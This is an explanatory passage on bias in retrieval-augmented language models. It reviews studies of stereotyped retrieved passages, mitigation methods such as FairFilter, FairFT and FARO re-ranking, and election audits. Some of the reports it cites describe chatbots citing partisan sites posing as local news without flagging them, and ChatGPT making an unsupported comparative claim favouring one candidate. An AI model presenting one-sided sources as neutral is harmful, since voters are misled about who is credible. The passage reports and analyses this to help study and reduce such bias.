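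Parihar and Cheng suggest that writing out reasons reinforces stereotyped associations. The prompt may also have contributed, because it required the model to explain its choice step by step and cite supporting documents, even though a general passage was unlikely to show whom Julius had rescued. A model that has to find a reason in irrelevant text may fall back on a stereotype. The prompt did not offer "cannot tell" as an option, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems that can decline to answer.

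The paper describes the model's reasoning as highly faithful to the documents, partly because 74.78% of the words in its explanations also appeared in them. That is weak evidence, since any two English texts share many common words, and a model can copy words from a passage without basing its choice on it. The paper also reports a test in which the reasoning was cut short at several points and the model answered from what remained. That answer matched the final one 60% of the time. This is better evidence that the reasoning affected the choice, but it comes from a limited sample and doesn't show which documents mattered.

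Systems that check their own evidence were also vulnerable to planted stereotypes. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to use Self-RAG, in which a model judges the passages it retrieves and the sentences it writes. Its gender score rose from 7.0 without retrieval to 17.6 with stereotyped sentences, while the ordinary system's rose from 10.0 to 24.0. CRAG, which discards passages it judges to be wrong and searches again, did worse than the ordinary system, reaching 30.0. Checking for relevance and support is not enough here, because a stereotyped sentence can be relevant to the question and fully support a stereotyped answer.

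### Filtering documents and retraining models

One remedy is to remove biased passages before the model answers. FairFilter, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, prompts the model to judge whether each passage could introduce bias, removes those that could, and then restores any that are essential to the question. When passages were retrieved from web pages with BM25, FairFilter cut Llama 3 8B's agreement with stereotypes from 15.2% to 4.3% without reducing accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B's agreement fell from 40.7% to 5.6%, but the model lost about half the accuracy it had gained from retrieval.

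The filter's quality depends on how well the model judges the passages. Mistral 7B's agreement rose from 37.4% to 38.4%. GPT-4o mini's agreement, tested with Contriever, rose from 22.6% to 25.6%, so a more capable model did not guarantee a better result.

Rewriting the passages keeps more of their content. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala had GPT-3.5 summarize the stereotyped sentences in neutral language before another model answered. This lowered the gender score of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 24.0 to 18.3, and GPT-3.5's own score from 14.5 to 6.4. Putting examples of unbiased answers in the prompt was less reliable and raised GPT-3.5's score to 25.2.

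They also retrained three models on 8,000 dialogues, each with a preferred, less biased response and a rejected one. When the retrieved documents were stereotyped sentences, the models' bias scores fell from 24.0 to 21.7, from 14.7 to 10.1 and from 4.6 to 3.3. But all three models were still more biased with these documents than the original versions were without retrieval.

Developers can instead train the search, as Zhang, Li and colleagues do with FairFT. It measures how much each document raises the probability of a fair answer, then trains the search to rank helpful documents higher. With web pages, Llama 3.2 1B's agreement fell from 57.1% with ordinary Contriever to 24.2% with FairFT, and accuracy hardly changed. But Llama 3 8B's agreement fell only from 25.0% to 24.7%, or to 22.0% when the search was trained on the smaller model's responses.

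### Ranking documents to limit bias

FARO, the method that Zhao and colleagues developed, leaves the model and the original search unchanged and chooses a different set of documents. Researchers first vary the mix of documents to estimate how strongly each position affects a particular model. FARO then adjusts the score of every candidate document:

adjusted score = relevance − penalty × position weight × group label

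The group label is −1 or 1. For each question, FARO finds the selection and order with the highest total score. It tries 81 penalties and keeps the most relevant result whose predicted bias across all the questions is no more than 0.1 in either direction.

The table compares ordinary retrieval with FARO when the model gets five documents. A relevance of 1 means FARO kept the five most relevant of 20 candidates, and 0 means it kept the five least relevant.

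| Model | Political bias before | After | Relevance | Gender bias before | After | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.25 | 0.04 | 0.999 | −0.66 | −0.13 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.13 | 1.000 | −0.42 | −0.25 | 0.972 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.37 | 0.08 | 0.893 | −0.50 | −0.15 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.877 | −0.48 | −0.09 | 0.953 |

The measured bias was within the limit in 17 of 24 cases, which covered both kinds of bias and selections of two, three and five documents. Qwen's political answers with three documents lost the most relevance, about 19% of the scale.

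FARO's effect on accuracy is unknown, because the test questions had no right answers and relevance was measured as similarity to the question. FARO also needs documents labelled by group and handles only two groups at a time. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that every question should have balanced answers. Equal treatment of two political opinions may be a reasonable aim, but on a factual question, promoting less relevant documents for balance could hide the evidence that settles it.

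### Slanted sources that support the answer

A chatbot can also favour one side by choosing partisan sources and reporting them accurately. In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, published in Politico an audit of chatbots' answers about elections. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of 168 answers from seven chatbots cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

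The rate was 70.8% for ChatGPT, 54.2% for Copilot and Perplexity, 50% for Claude, 41.7% for Gemini, 37.5% for Meta AI and 29.2% for Grok. Each figure appears to come from 24 answers, so small differences between chatbots mean little. NewsGuard built its questions around 12 partisan sites, and people asking ordinary election questions might see such sites less often.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. This doesn't prove that the chatbots were biased toward the left, because the left-leaning networks had published much more often. But a voter would see the imbalance whether it came from the model, the search or the supply of articles.

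NPR found a similar problem in October. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that ChatGPT drew on such sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that when asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and credited him with the "most detailed published affordability plan". ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann.

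Those stories might support every detail of McCann's plan, but they could not support the claim that it was the most detailed, which requires a comparison with his rivals' plans. A careful check of support could catch that claim. But if ChatGPT had described McCann's plan accurately and left out everyone else's, the same check would not have revealed the omission.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with NewsGuard, found that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories spread by foreign states. AI summaries in search results did so less often, but still most of the time. Partisan coverage may be harder to resist than false stories, though, because a model can use other evidence to contradict a false claim, but a one-sided article may not contain one.

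### Separate tests for support and fairness

A combined score can hide which fault a system has. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which four chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources in 90% of their election answers. Only about 36% of the answers contained a factual error, so more than half seem to have had other faults that correcting facts would not fix.

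Unsupported claims can also become a source of bias when retrieval helps some people more than others. Suppose the benefits office finds that 20% of its model's claims are unsupported, both for claimants who write in English and for those who write in another language. With retrieval, the rate falls to 5% for the first group and 12% for the second. Both groups get better answers, but a gap of seven percentage points has appeared. The office would see it only by calculating

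change in gap = gap with retrieval − gap without retrieval

Parihar and Cheng, like both teams led by Zhang, measured stereotypes, while Zhao and colleagues measured preferences between two groups. None of them compared unsupported claims in answers to different groups of users. To make that comparison, the office would have to give its own system equivalent questions from each group, with and without its records, and count the unsupported claims separately. It would also need to check whether the recommendations differ between groups.
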